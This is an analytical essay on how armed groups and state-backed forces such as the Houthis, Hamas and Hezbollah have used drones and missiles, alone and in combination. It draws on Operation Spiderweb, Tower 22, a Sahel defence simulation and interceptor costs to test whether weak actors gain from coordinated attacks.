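Estimates of the damage vary widely. The Security Service of Ukraine claims that it destroyed 41 aircraft, and *June 1, 2025* gives the service's estimate of the damage as more than $7 billion. President Zelensky said that half of the 41 were beyond repair, according to Meduza's *Ukraine's Spiderweb operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft* (2025). American officials estimated that no more than 20 aircraft were hit and about 10 were destroyed, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). Reuters also reported that Russia denies losing any aircraft and says it will repair the damaged ones.

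Janes, a defence intelligence company, matched videos of the attack to satellite images. It counted 12 aircraft destroyed (11 bombers and a transport plane), two damaged and eight possibly damaged. This is probably the most reliable estimate because it identifies individual aircraft, although satellites can miss lighter damage.

By Janes's count, Ukraine destroyed about one aircraft for every ten drones it flew. If 41 aircraft were worth $7 billion, 12 of average value would be worth about $2 billion, or nearly 9,000 times the price of the drones. But that price leaves out the trucks, the warehouses, the pilots' training, 18 months of work by an intelligence service, and Ukraine's drone industry. SLDinfo's *Operation Spider Web* (2025) credits the country with more than 500 drone manufacturers and over 100,000 trained operators.

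*Ukraine Attack the Spider's Web Still Needs Humans*, from the European security think tank CEPA, attributes the attack's success more to planning, creativity and deception than to advanced hardware. That fits the sceptics' view, but it doesn't show that a weaker actor would need everything Ukraine had. Few people seem to have worked on the plan inside Russia. Ukraine's security service also rejected a simpler version because it would do too little damage, but an armed group might settle for less.

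### What software could replace

The obvious reply to the sceptics is that autonomy can replace the trained people weak actors are short of. In *Readings* (2014), a commentary on a draft of Gilli and Gilli's article, Anderson suggested that automation might make drones easier to use, but thought this was some way off. It is closer now if one operator can run 100 vehicles. Calcara and colleagues object that advanced weapons have usually required better personnel, not fewer people. This was true of the Reaper, but it isn't true of every weapon, since a shop-bought quadcopter is much easier to fly than older aircraft.

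Spiderweb helps to show which inputs software could replace:

| Input | What Ukraine used | Could software replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Piloting | Some of its best operators, after months of practice | Largely |
| Planning | 18 months of work, with few people knowing the full plan | Partly |
| Engineering | Specialists who adapted the drones and their containers | Partly, since someone still has to build and test things |
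| Explosives | The security service's own supply | No |
| Stock | 150 drones, with a large industry behind them | No |
| Safe territory | Ukraine itself, where the pilots could train | No |
| Secrecy | Vetted agents and screened drivers | No, though fewer people would need to know |

How much autonomous software helps a weak actor depends on which input is scarcest. Suppose a group has three pilots who can each fly one drone, 12 armed drones, and enough safe space to prepare eight of them unnoticed. It can launch only three at once because it has only three pilots. If software lets each pilot control 10 drones, the group can launch eight, the most it has space to prepare. That more than doubles the size of the attack, but better software would add nothing more until the group found more space. A state sponsor can raise several limits together by supplying drones, training people and giving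 them somewhere to practise.

The limits also affect one another. Replacing 20 pilots with one removes 19 people who might talk or attract attention, so software can make secrecy easier, though it can't provide it. Sceptics who treat secrecy as a separate barrier therefore probably underestimate autonomy. But a planner who relies on a company's AI model may leave that company a record of the plan.

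Shortages of explosives and drones are harder to overcome. A better plan can make a small supply go further, but it can't replace drones that the group has already used. Software should therefore help more with the single big attack that Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage expect than with a campaign that uses up weapons every week.

### What the view predicts

If the sceptics are right, a group's capability should depend on its sponsorship and how long it has trained. A group that receives advanced weapons, as the Houthis have from Iran, should become more capable, but only after it has learned to use them. If the supplies stop, its capability should decline even while commercial drones keep improving. Groups with neither a sponsor nor long training should rarely use advanced tactics, and only with small numbers of weapons.

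Comparing groups with and without sponsors could mislead, because governments may choose to support groups that are already effective. The rarity of a new method is also weak evidence on its own, because some groups may not want it, as Gilli and Gilli point out. Comparing the same group before and after a government began to supply it would be more informative, as would looking for groups that attempted a large or combined attack without such help and failed.

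## The view that plain attacks do most of the harm and defences catch up

A weak actor may not need a large or combined attack. If one drone can kill soldiers and one missile can make airlines cancel their flights, a group has little reason to attempt the difficult task of making several kinds of weapon arrive together. A related claim is that a group that finds an effective combination will keep its advantage only until defenders adjust. Either claim could be true without the other, and the evidence for them comes from different wars.

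### Golden shots

ACLED's *A Red Sea hall of mirrors* (2025) argues that the Houthis don't need many weapons. The group launched more than 520 attacks between October 2023 and June 2025, including 155 strikes on Israeli territory. Most of the early strikes against Israel did little damage. ACLED says a few successful strikes, which it calls "golden shots", maintain a sense of risk that the failed ones could not create.

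The best example is Ben Gurion, Israel's main airport. The Houthis attacked Israel almost daily between December 2024 and January 2025, yet flight numbers began to recover in December and kept recovering. On 4 May 2025 a missile hit the airport and injured four people, and several airlines suspended all their flights to Israel. Traffic that month was 13% lower than in May 2019, but the war in Gaza had already reduced flights, so the suspensions are better evidence of the missile's effect.

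Shipping fits the argument less well. Ships kept using the southern entrance to the Red Sea after the Houthis hijacked a cargo ship in November 2023, and through a peak in attacks in early December. Traffic dropped suddenly only after 18 December, when a committee that advises marine insurers in London enlarged the area it considered high-risk. Insurance premiums for war damage rose by 900% over the following weeks. Later successful attacks, such as the sinking of the Rubymar, raised premiums again but hardly changed the number of ships passing through. The accumulation of attacks seems to have affected shipping more than any single hit did.

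Neither case required weapons to arrive together, which supports the claim that coordination is often unnecessary. But a missile that can reach Tel Aviv is neither cheap nor simple, and ACLED attributes much of the Houthis' power to technology from Iran, so a golden shot may still need a state sponsor.

It may also need a lot of attempts. If each attack has a probability q of succeeding, and the attacks don't affect one another, the probability that at least one of n attacks succeeds is

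1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attack has a 10% chance of success, a group needs 22 attacks for a 90% chance of at least one success. If better defences cut the chance per attack to 1%, the same 22 attacks give only a 20% chance, and the group needs 230 to get back to 90%. Better defences therefore hinder groups that repeat simple attacks as well as those that attempt sophisticated ones. Russia can afford to persist with Shaheds that hit their targets less than 10% of the time, according to CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*. Few armed groups could afford to do the same.

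### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 a single drone killed three American soldiers and wounded more than 70 other people at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan. Iran-backed militias had been attacking American positions in the region for months, and this was the only strike in that campaign to kill American troops.

Officials first thought the drone got through because troops had mistaken it for an American one returning to base, according to The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*. But about a week later, Horton, Nakashima and Oakford reported an initial military assessment that nobody had detected it, in *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*.

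The Army's full investigation, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained in redacted form, reached a different conclusion. Radar had picked up an unknown object about four minutes before the explosion, but nobody assessed it as a threat or ordered the base to take cover. The watch team said they had seen only two objects, which they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. About 90 minutes earlier, they had received a warning that militias were discussing an attack. Investigators also found exhaustion, inadequate drills and confusion about who could make decisions, and judged that the attack was most likely preventable.

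The base had electronic defences but nothing that could shoot a drone down. Four months earlier, the Army's regional command had turned down a request for such a system, because it had only one available and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployment.

The attack on Tower 22 showed that one drone can do serious harm to the world's richest military, but it may not have been simple in every respect. The drone was Iranian-made, and The Washington Post raises the possibility that the militants timed the attack deliberately, which would have required some knowledge of the base's routine. The attack was also unusually successful, so anyone who judges simple attacks by it alone will overestimate them. Defenders shot down two other drones that attacked nearby sites in Syria, and the rest of the campaign killed no American troops.

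### A simulation of better defences

The Army responded to Tower 22 with shorter night shifts, more leaders and more training. Lyammouri and Milnes ran a simulation based on their 245 incidents in West and Central Africa to find out what better equipment might achieve. They could not tell from the incidents alone, because defenders had used counter-drone equipment in only ten.

They compared four tiers of investment. Tier 0 has no dedicated counter-drone equipment. Tier 1 is equipment that soldiers carry, and costs about $150,000. Tier 2 is an integrated defence that links radar, jammers and interceptors, and costs about $2 million per site plus $400,000 a year. Tier 3 adds microwave and laser weapons.

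An AI model extracted details of each incident from published reports and flagged inconsistencies for analysts to check. Where a report left something out, such as the number of drones, Lyammouri and Milnes estimated a range from other incidents and from Ukrainian data. The simulation has 386 variables, 87 of them uncertain. For each combination of site, threat and defence, it simulates a year of attacks like those on record 10,000 times, using different values each time.

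The integrated defence cut expected losses by 48 to 89%, depending on the kind of site:

| Site | Yearly loss without counter-drone equipment | Yearly loss with an integrated defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military base | 21 deaths | About 3 deaths | About 86% |
| Industrial mine | $30 million | $3.3 million | 89% |
| Pipeline | $625 million | $323 million | 48% |
| Strategic site in a capital | 3 days of airport closure | About half a day | About 83% |

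Lyammouri and Milnes call these model outputs illustrative and warn against basing any purchase directly on them. The figures for mines are especially speculative because nobody had yet recorded a drone strike on a mine in the Sahel. The costs assume that each site has trained maintainers, spare parts and reliable power. Sceptics argue that weak actors lack the organisation to use advanced weapons, and some of the armies fighting those actors may also lack the organisation to use advanced defences.

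The simulation gives mixed support to the view that plain attacks do most of the harm. How often a site was attacked affected its losses more than any choice of equipment. Massed launches like the one at Gao made up about 1% of attacks and caused about 2% of casualties at a site with an integrated defence. But combined assaults, in which drones supported fighters on the ground, made up 16% of attacks on military bases and caused 65% of expected casualties. On those figures, a combined assault causes nearly ten times as many expected casualties as the average of all other attacks.

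That doesn't show that the combination itself was responsible. Fifty armed fighters would be dangerous even without a drone, and the simulation includes no ground assaults without drones for comparison. Lyammouri and Milnes also had to assume how often ground fighters succeed after losing their drone.

Drone defences don't stop the ground force. Even at Tier 3, combined assaults accounted for 81% of the casualties that remained. Fighter aircraft may do better. In all six recorded cases where they responded to a combined assault, most of them in Nigeria, the aircraft repelled it or held it at the perimeter.

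The gains also shrink as attackers improve. Lyammouri and Milnes project that a year of more frequent and more skilful attacks would roughly double losses at a site whose equipment stayed the same. A base that bought an integrated defence would still lose about 68% less than an undefended base does today, but a defended pipeline would lose about as much as an undefended one does today. They also assume that even a Tier 3 site keeps fewer interceptors ready than the 25 drones launched at Gao. If they are right, defenders can catch up but must keep spending to avoid falling behind again.

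### What an interception is worth

Whether defenders can afford this depends on how one counts the cost. In *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence*, Shiffer (2024), a US Navy commander, notes that the Navy fires missiles costing $2 million to $3.9 million or more at Houthi weapons worth between $30,000 and $1 million. Shiffer objects that this comparison leaves out the value of the ship, and tries to estimate how much a successful defence saves.

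On one day in January 2024, American and British forces spent about $17 million on munitions to defeat a Houthi attack. Later that month the Houthis hit the tanker Marlin Luanda, which caught fire and nearly sank. Replacing the ship would have cost about $60 million, and its cargo was worth about the same. Shiffer puts the ratio of defensive spending to potential loss at 1 to 9.4, although $17 million against $120 million is closer to 1 to 7.

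The principle is right, but the calculation treats every weapon as if it would have destroyed a ship. Suppose a drone has a one in ten chance of hitting a tanker, and a hit would do $12 million of damage. Left alone, the drone would cause $1.2 million of damage on average, which is less than the price of the cheapest missile on Shiffer's list. If a hit would destroy the whole $120 million, the average rises to $12 million, and even the most expensive of those missiles costs much less than that. The danger to the crew could justify firing in either case.

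Shiffer's largest ratio, 588 to 1, is much less convincing. It divides the $10 billion that Shiffer gives as the daily cost of closing the Suez Canal by the $17 million spent on that one day's defence. But the $10 billion appears to be the value of goods that a blockage delayed, most of which would have arrived eventually. Shiffer also says that more than 55% of shipping had already diverted around Africa, so the navies had only partly kept the route open.

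Even a defender who gets good value from each missile can run out, because factories can't always replace interceptors as fast as they are fired. In the first week of March 2026, the United Arab Emirates detected more than 1,000 Iranian drones and hundreds of missiles, according to Goxho (2026). The Army refused to send a better system to Tower 22 because of this kind of shortage, since the command had only one to give and it was wanted at two sites.

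### Cheap interceptors over Ukraine

Ukraine has partly solved both problems with interceptor drones, which chase and destroy other drones. By January 2026 its forces were receiving more than 1,500 a day, according to Euronews (2026). C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) reports that interceptors account for a third of the Russian aerial targets destroyed over the country, and more than 70% of the Shaheds brought down over Kyiv in February.

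A Patriot missile costs more than $3 million, about 85 times as much as a $35,000 Shahed. Interceptor drones cost up to $3,000 on average, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026). Ukraine could therefore use 11 interceptor drones against each Shahed and still spend less than Russia, not counting crews and radar. Interceptor drones also save scarce missiles for targets that only a missile can stop.

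Ukraine's overall interception rate fell during 2025, then rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 90% in March 2026, according to *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026). The share of weapons that Ukraine failed to stop fell by about half between those two months, so Russia would have had to launch nearly twice as many to get the same number through.

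Russia has since turned to faster, jet-powered Shaheds. In late October, Ukraine was stopping nearly 60% of one jet model, the Geran-4, according to *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones* (Murdoch, 2026). A month later, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reported rates of 77% for jet Shaheds and 91% for other drones over one week. The two reports may not cover exactly the same models, so the improvement could be smaller than it looks. Jets made up nearly four-fifths of the drones Ukraine failed to stop that week.

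This seems to fit the view's prediction that attackers gain an advantage and then lose part of it within months. But the advantage came from a better drone rather than a new combination, and both sides are warring states with large industries. A weak actor would probably take longer than Russia to produce a new model, and many governments that face armed groups would struggle to match Ukraine's defences. Allen (2026), in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, finds that accessible drones have given armed groups in Africa an advantage, and that governments will need several layers of defence to respond.

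### When more investment favours the defender

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) make the theoretical case that defences eventually catch up when attackers and defenders both invest more. For example, a defender with few troops leaves gaps along a long border. Adding troops on both sides helps the attacker at first, because a larger force can push through a gap. Eventually the defender has enough troops to hold every point, and the attacker's advantage disappears.

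They find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws. An attacker finds A of them at random and a defender independently finds and fixes D. The expected number that the attacker can still use is

A × (N − D) ÷ N

With 10 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Expected number the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
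| 5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

If a richer defender finds flaws twice as fast as the attacker, the attacker's best result falls from 2.5 to 1.25, and nothing is left once the attacker has found five. That is encouraging for a strong defender facing a weak actor. But the model leaves out newly added flaws, and real software changes all the time.

Four conditions are together enough to produce the pattern, although it can also arise without them. First, the defender can win at any point where it is fully prepared. Second, with enough investment, it can be fully prepared at every point. Third, until then, the attacker can exploit the gaps. Fourth, the overall damage depends on what happens at each point, so a single breakthrough is enough to do harm, and an attack does no harm if it fails at every point.

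Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably fails the test of full preparation, because a ship can't surround itself with a wall of interceptors. If it fires one interceptor at each missile and 90% of them work, an average of one missile gets through from a group of 10, and 10 from a group of 100. More investment by both sides therefore keeps favouring the attacker. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover and engage several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "plausible but far from certain".

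Their model covers a single round of fighting, so it can't show defenders learning from one attack to the next. In the model, defenders catch up by having more of the same thing. The argument also fails if defenders don't invest, a point *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes about companies' computer security. Tower 22's owner was wealthy but had decided to put its defences elsewhere. A defender with hundreds of bases has to decide how much protection each one deserves, and an attacker needs to find only one that is lightly defended.

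### How to test the view

If this view is right, repeated simple attacks should cause most of the harm that weak actors do, and new combinations of systems should work less well once defenders have had time to respond. That decline should be fastest where defenders have money and a reason to spend it, and it might not happen at all where they do nothing.

The prediction that simple attacks will do most of the harm could be true even if coordination makes weapons more effective. Suppose that 95 of every 100 attacks are simple and do one unit of damage each, while the other five are combined and do 10 units each. Simple attacks then cause 95 units of damage in total, and combined ones cause 50. A useful record of attacks therefore has to count both the number of attacks and the damage from each, and include ordinary failures as well as famous successes. A combination that kept working for years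 against a defender that had spent heavily to stop it would be strong evidence against the view.

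## What state-backed groups achieved by combining weapons

Several groups armed by Iran fought with single weapons for years before they began combining them, so their record is the closest thing to a test of whether combining weapons helps. The Houthis have the longest record. Since November 2023 they have attacked merchant ships, warships and Israel, sometimes with one missile and sometimes with drones, missiles and boats together. There are fewer cases from Hamas and Hezbollah, though some of their attacks were much deadlier.

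### The strikes on Saudi oil

The Houthis claimed the September 2019 attack on Abqaiq, but a state probably carried it out. According to the Saudi military, only the 18 drones flew at Abqaiq itself, while four of the seven cruise missiles hit a second site, the Khurais oil field, and the other three fell short. So as many as 22 of the 25 weapons hit one of the two sites.

The Houthis said they had used ten drones. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Britain, France and Germany blamed Iran, which denied responsibility. UN experts who monitor the arms embargo on Yemen concluded in January 2020 that the Houthis had not launched the attack, partly because the weapons came from the north and probably could not have reached the sites from Yemen. According to Levant News' *Yemen's Houthi militia in possession of new arms*, the experts also found that the Houthis had acquired new weapons resembling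 Iranian ones, but did not say whether Iran's government had delivered them.

*The Houthi Model* (Black, 2025) credits the Houthis with two other multi-drone strikes that year, one on Saudi oil tankers and one on the Shaybah oil field. The tanker claim appears to confuse two attacks in May 2019. Tankers were damaged off the Emirati coast, which the United States blamed on Iran, and two days later the Houthis claimed a drone attack on pumping stations along a Saudi pipeline. American officials later concluded that even the pipeline drones had come from Iraq. At Shaybah, in August, ten drones started a fire at a gas plant, but oil production continued.

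So the strike that most plausibly belongs to the Houthis used one kind of weapon and did little damage, while the Abqaiq strike, which probably came from Iran, used two kinds and did enormous damage. That difference can't be credited to the combination, because Iran would also have had better weapons and the Saudi defences were not ready for an attack from that direction. If the UN experts were right, Abqaiq is evidence of what a state can do with drones and cruise missiles, and it tells us almost nothing about weak actors.

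### Twenty-one weapons, no hits

The Houthis launched their own large combined attack on 9 January 2024, sending 18 one-way attack drones, two cruise missiles and a ballistic missile towards Red Sea shipping lanes where dozens of merchant vessels were sailing. Jets from an American aircraft carrier, three American destroyers and a British one shot down all 21, as Schuler (2024) reported in *Houthis Launch 'Complex Attack' on Shipping in Red Sea*. No ship reported damage. At the $35,000 that Black gives as the price of a Shahed-type drone, the 18 drones would have cost about $630,000.

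American media described it as probably the largest Houthi attack on shipping up to then, but it does not seem to have saturated the defence. Three weeks earlier, a single American destroyer had shot down a wave of 14 drones, according to the *Houthi Explainer*, a timeline from the United States Institute of Peace. Twenty-one weapons may have been too few to overwhelm several warships and a carrier's jets.

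The Houthis tried again on a smaller scale in December 2024, against two American destroyers escorting three supply ships. On 1 December they fired three ballistic missiles, three drones and a cruise missile at the group, and eight days later they sent several drones and another cruise missile. The *Final report* of the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen (2025) lists no damage from either attack.

### Hits per weapon

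USIP gives the number of weapons for most attacks in early 2024, which allows a rough comparison. The table covers weapons that the Houthis sent towards ships or over the sea between 1 January and 6 March. Weapons count as combined only if USIP lists them in the same attack.

| How the Houthis sent them | Weapons | Recorded hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles, without drones | 36 | 8 | 22% |
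| Drones, without missiles | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Drones and missiles together | 25 | 0 | 0% |

We can't tell from the table whether combining weapons helped or hurt, although the combined weapons appeared to do worse. Of the 25 weapons in the bottom row, 21 were drones, which rarely hit anything however the Houthis sent them. At the hit rates in the first two rows, those 21 drones and the two ballistic missiles sent with them would score about 1.4 hits on average, with roughly a 22% chance of none.

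It does suggest that the kind of weapon mattered a great deal. The gap between missiles and drones could be even larger, because the count leaves out drones that crashed unseen. It also leaves out any hits on two ships that suffered minor damage from missiles, since USIP doesn't say how many there were. The weapons that hit ships were mostly the expensive ones, which is some evidence against the view that coordination makes cheap weapons effective.

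Even the missiles were unreliable at long range. Israel told the UN panel that the Houthis fired 101 ballistic missiles at it between September 2024 and early July 2025. Israel intercepted 57, 38 failed, and four struck, including the "golden shot" at Ben Gurion airport. A 38% failure rate would spoil many plans for a combined attack, because an attacker who wants ten missiles to arrive together would have to launch about 16.

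### The ships that sank

The Houthis sank four merchant ships between November 2023 and July 2025. They sank the first, the Rubymar, without combining weapons. On 18 February 2024 they fired two ballistic missiles at it, and one hit. The ship drifted for almost two weeks and sank on 2 March with 21,000 tons of fertiliser aboard. Four days later a single missile killed three people on the True Confidence, which stayed afloat.

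From June 2024 the Houthis relied more on boats. That month an explosive boat crippled the Tutor. The crew abandoned the ship, which sank after further attacks. In August the Houthis used small boats, an explosive boat and unidentified projectiles to attack the Sounion, a tanker carrying 150,000 tonnes of crude oil. The tanker caught fire and lost power. Two days later Houthi fighters boarded the crewless ship and set off explosives on its deck, but salvagers towed it away and unloaded the oil.

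The other two ships sank within days of each other in July 2025. The National's *Houthis' tactical upgrade in Red Sea attacks and what it means* describes armed skiffs, explosive boats, drones and missiles converging on the Magic Seas and then on the Eternity C with "near-perfect synchronicity". The UN panel lists small boats, gunfire, grenades and "unknown projectiles" in the Magic Seas attack, followed by explosive charges after the crew had left. For the Eternity C, it lists five rocket-propelled grenades fired from several small boats, and four reported deaths. Neither list shows that different weapons arrived at the same moment. However, the panel calls the two attacks the most severe and coordinated of the campaign, so it may have known more than it listed.

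The panel's list covers incidents from August 2024 to July 2025, and sorting them by weapon gives a second comparison. Repeated attacks on one ship within a few days count as one, and the comparison excludes an incident in which a boat only shone a laser at a ship.

| What the Houthis used | Attacks | Ships hit | Ships sunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of weapon on record | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Boats along with missiles or other projectiles, against merchant ships | 6 | 4 | 2 |
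| Drones and missiles, against ships with a naval escort | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Attacks that involved boats and other weapons hit 67% of their targets, compared with 43% for single-weapon attacks. This is weak evidence that combining weapons helps. The Eternity C is in the second row because of The National's description. If the UN list is right and the attackers used only grenades, the rates become 60% and 47%, and each row has one sinking. The list is also inconsistent, since its summary reports that the Houthis hit three tankers but its entries describe hits on five.

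The difference in severity is stronger evidence than the difference in hit rates. The Sounion, the Magic Seas and the Tutor were all abandoned by their crews before the Houthis returned to do more damage. Missiles alone can damage a ship, but people in boats can stay with it and continue the attack. This approach divides the work between missiles and boat crews rather than saturating the ship's defences, and it doesn't need split-second timing.

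This approach does require that no naval forces be nearby. The National reported complaints in July 2025 that neither ship had naval support nearby, which left private guards to face the attackers. The January 2024 attack used far more weapons but faced five warships, so comparing the two cases gives better evidence about the value of an escort than about how to combine weapons.

### The effect on shipping came first

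The Houthis disrupted trade much more than they damaged ships. Reuters' *Red Sea attacks* counted 43 ships attacked in the early months after the first hijacking, with direct hits on 21. Most of those ships sailed on. Yet the UN panel reports that traffic through the Suez Canal fell by 70%, that the detour around Africa adds about two weeks to a voyage, and that the average price of moving a container rose from $1,660 in 2023 to nearly $6,000 in 2024.

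The panel's estimate that Egypt is losing around $800 million a month in canal revenue looks too high. The panel bases it on revenue of about $10 billion a year and a loss of more than 70%. A 70% loss would be about $580 million a month, and $800 million would be almost all the revenue.

The timing of the disruption is the best evidence that combined attacks did not cause it. Before the war, more than 2,100 ships a month passed through the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. Traffic dropped suddenly in December 2023, when the Houthis were mostly firing one kind of weapon at a time. By February 2024 it was down to about 850 ships a month, and it stayed near that level until at least August, although the Houthis had added boats to their attacks by then. If combined attacks had driven ships away, there should have been a second drop.

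The owners still using the route in summer 2024 may have been those willing to accept almost any risk, which could hide an effect of the later attacks. But the main loss of traffic had already happened. The National Interest's *The Houthis Proved Ballistic Missiles Can Hit Moving Vessels* similarly notes that the Houthis disrupted world trade in 2024 even though their weapons performed poorly.

### Where the weapons and the knowledge came from

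The Houthis say they design and build their own drones. Black doubts this because models such as the Qasef-1 are nearly identical to Iranian ones and often carry serial numbers that match drones made in Iran. An earlier UN report, summarised by TRENDS MENA, partly supports the Houthi claim. It found that workers in Houthi areas assemble most types of drone, explosive boat and short-range rocket, but it did not list longer-range ballistic missiles among these weapons. The workers use engines and electronics that middlemen buy in Europe, the Middle East and Asia.

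The two accounts are fairly consistent if the designs are Iranian, many parts come from the open market and the assembly is local. Iran's government admits only to political support. UN investigators have often been cautious about its exact role. According to Crisis Group, one panel found that Iran had broken the embargo because it "failed to take the necessary measures" to prevent the supply of missiles and drones, which is a weaker charge than sending them. The report summarised by TRENDS MENA did not confirm that Iran was directly involved.

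Later seizures are strong evidence that Iran supplied the Houthis. In June 2025 Yemeni government forces stopped a boat carrying more than 750 tons of ammunition and equipment. The UN panel says the cargo included cruise, anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles with Iranian characteristics, manuals in Farsi and DNA kits from the Iranian police. The panel had no arms expert that year and had not yet inspected the cargo, so it relied largely on the account of the Yemeni government, which is at war with the Houthis. Other shipments came from China. One container declared as aluminium pipes and steel held mostly undeclared goods, including carbon fibre for drone wings.

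Training is harder to document than hardware. Confidential sources told the panel that Hezbollah specialists were still in Yemen, advising the Houthis on missiles and drones. The Council on Foreign Relations says Iran's Revolutionary Guard helps advise the Houthi command and supplies weapons the group could not get by itself. The Houthis also had time to practise. Long War Journal's *Houthi naval attacks in the Red Sea* documented 40 earlier attacks at sea, which began with rocket-propelled grenades and grew more complex, probably with Iranian help.

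Information about targets may be the least visible kind of support. In January 2024 an American admiral said Iran was "very directly involved" in the attacks on shipping, according to USIP. Iranian ships appear to have passed on the positions of vessels, but the attacks continued after those ships had left by mid-April. Anyone can also buy some of the equipment the Houthis need. In November 2024 Yemeni customs officers found ten receivers for ships' tracking signals in a container of school supplies. The Houthis still made mistakes, such as firing at a tanker full of Russian oil.

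The American air campaign of March to May 2025 gives only a partial indication of how much the Houthis would lose without Iran, because it destroyed stocks rather than stopping deliveries. The United States told the UN panel that more than 800 strikes had greatly reduced ballistic missile launches and also reduced drone launches. Military experts from several countries told the panel that the effect was limited because the Houthis still knew how to build more. Two months after the campaign ended, the Houthis sank two ships in quick succession, relying heavily on small boats, grenades and explosive charges.

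The Houthis' long-range missiles probably depend on Iran, or at least on parts and expertise from Iran, while their boat attacks seem to depend more on trained crews, a nearby coast and target ships that have no escort. But the Houthis control a large part of Yemen, with its taxes, ports and telephone networks, so even their home-made weapons come from a group that is much more like a state than a typical armed group.

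### Hamas on 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas launched the deadliest combined attack by an armed group in this period. Hamas and its allies fired thousands of rockets from Gaza into Israel, drones attacked surveillance posts and weapons along the border, and several thousand fighters broke through the fence in dozens of places. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

Combining weapons clearly had an effect here. The rockets sent soldiers and civilians into shelters, and the drones, which were the cheapest part of the attack, made it harder for commanders to see where the fighters were. But the fighters on the ground did nearly all of the killing. As with the Sahel simulation, there is also no similar assault without drones to compare this one with.

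Israel had also left the border thinly guarded. Its intelligence services had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year before, but judged that Hamas could not carry it out. A better-prepared army might have stopped the same combination of weapons, so Israel's mistake partly explains the result.

Iran had given Hamas money, weapons and training for years, but its part in the 7 October attack is less certain. American officials said soon afterwards that the attack had surprised some Iranian leaders. Hamas built many of its rockets in Gaza and flew small commercial drones. If Iran didn't plan the attack, it is evidence that a long-supported group can coordinate a complex operation itself. But Hamas had governed Gaza for 16 years and had trained thousands of fighters, so the attack doesn't show that such coordination is easy.

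### Hezbollah before and after its losses

Hezbollah had more weapons than Hamas and a longer relationship with Iran, which Black says was already supplying it with drones in the early 2000s. Its largest combined attack of 2024 achieved little. On 25 August it said it had fired more than 320 rockets, followed by drones, at military sites in Israel. Israeli aircraft had bombed many of the launchers shortly before. One Israeli sailor died, apparently killed by an Israeli interceptor.

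A smaller attack on 13 October 2024 did much more harm. A Hezbollah drone hit the dining hall of an army training base near Binyamina, killing four soldiers and wounding about 60 others. Hezbollah said it had fired dozens of rockets elsewhere at the same time to keep the air defences busy. The rockets may have helped, but only Hezbollah knows whether it planned them as a diversion, and Israel was facing rockets and drones on most days anyway. One drone that reached a full dining hall could have done the same damage without any rockets.

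By the end of 2024, Israel had killed much of Hezbollah's leadership, and the fall of the Syrian government had cut the main land route for Iranian supplies. Hezbollah's methods have since become simpler. *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* (Crissy, 2026) reports that the group claimed more than 70 attacks with explosive drones between March and mid-August 2026. After a ceasefire in April, FPV drones became its main weapon against Israeli troops in southern Lebanon. Hezbollah probably assembles them in local workshops, for $300 to $400 each. Seventy of these drones, enough for one per attack, would cost less than a single Shahed.

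Some of these attacks cause serious injuries, like the one in mid-August in which a drone wounded an officer and two soldiers. Others have no effect. Hezbollah launched two drones later that month, and Israeli soldiers shot one down and lost contact with the other, according to Naharnet's *Israel says Hezbollah attacked forces in Ali al-Taher with drones* (2026).

Hezbollah went from firing hundreds of rockets at a time to sending one or two small drones. This looks like the decline that the sceptics predicted, but Hezbollah's targets also changed. In 2024 it was trying to reach bases deep inside Israel, and in 2026 it was fighting soldiers a few kilometres away, against whom a $400 drone may be the better weapon. Hezbollah also lost leaders and supplies within a few months of each other, so it's hard to know which loss mattered more.

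### The 2026 war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 gave Iran a strong reason to use its allies together, but the Houthis waited a month to join. On 28 March, they fired missiles at what they called "sensitive Israeli military sites", according to Chatham House's *What do Houthi attacks on Israel mean for the Iran war?* (2026). The Israeli military reportedly intercepted one aimed at Eilat, and it stopped two drones from Yemen on 30 March, according to the consultancy RANE.

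A Yemeni analyst told The Washington Times (2026) that an Iranian operations room was deciding the order in which the groups joined, with Hezbollah and the Iraqi factions before the Houthis. If so, Iran was coordinating the groups over weeks and across several countries. The Houthis' delay fits this account, but it could also be explained by reluctance to risk more American bombing.

The Houthis attacked Saudi Arabia's Abha airport on 13 July, announced a blockade of Saudi shipping a week later, and struck two tankers carrying Saudi crude two days after that, according to CSIS's *The Houthis Enter the Iran War and Everything Gets Worse*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Houthis target Red Sea shipping as US hits Iran* reports that Saudi state media confirmed an attack on one vessel. Saudi Arabia responded by striking Houthi targets around Hodeidah and on Kamaran Island, according to the Middle East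 Institute. On 25 July the Houthis attacked Saudi oil facilities on the Red Sea coast, writes Johnsen, a fellow at the research institute AGSI.

A suspected Houthi attack on a ship in the Red Sea killed four people in August, according to The Irish Times' *Four killed in suspected Houthi attack on vessel in Red Sea* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Houthis claim missile attack on Saudi ship in Red Sea* reports that the group claimed a missile attack on a Saudi military ship and its four escorts. These reports show that the Houthis still had missiles after two years of bombing. But they rarely give the number of weapons used or distinguish actual hits from claimed ones, so they add little to the comparison between single and combined attacks.

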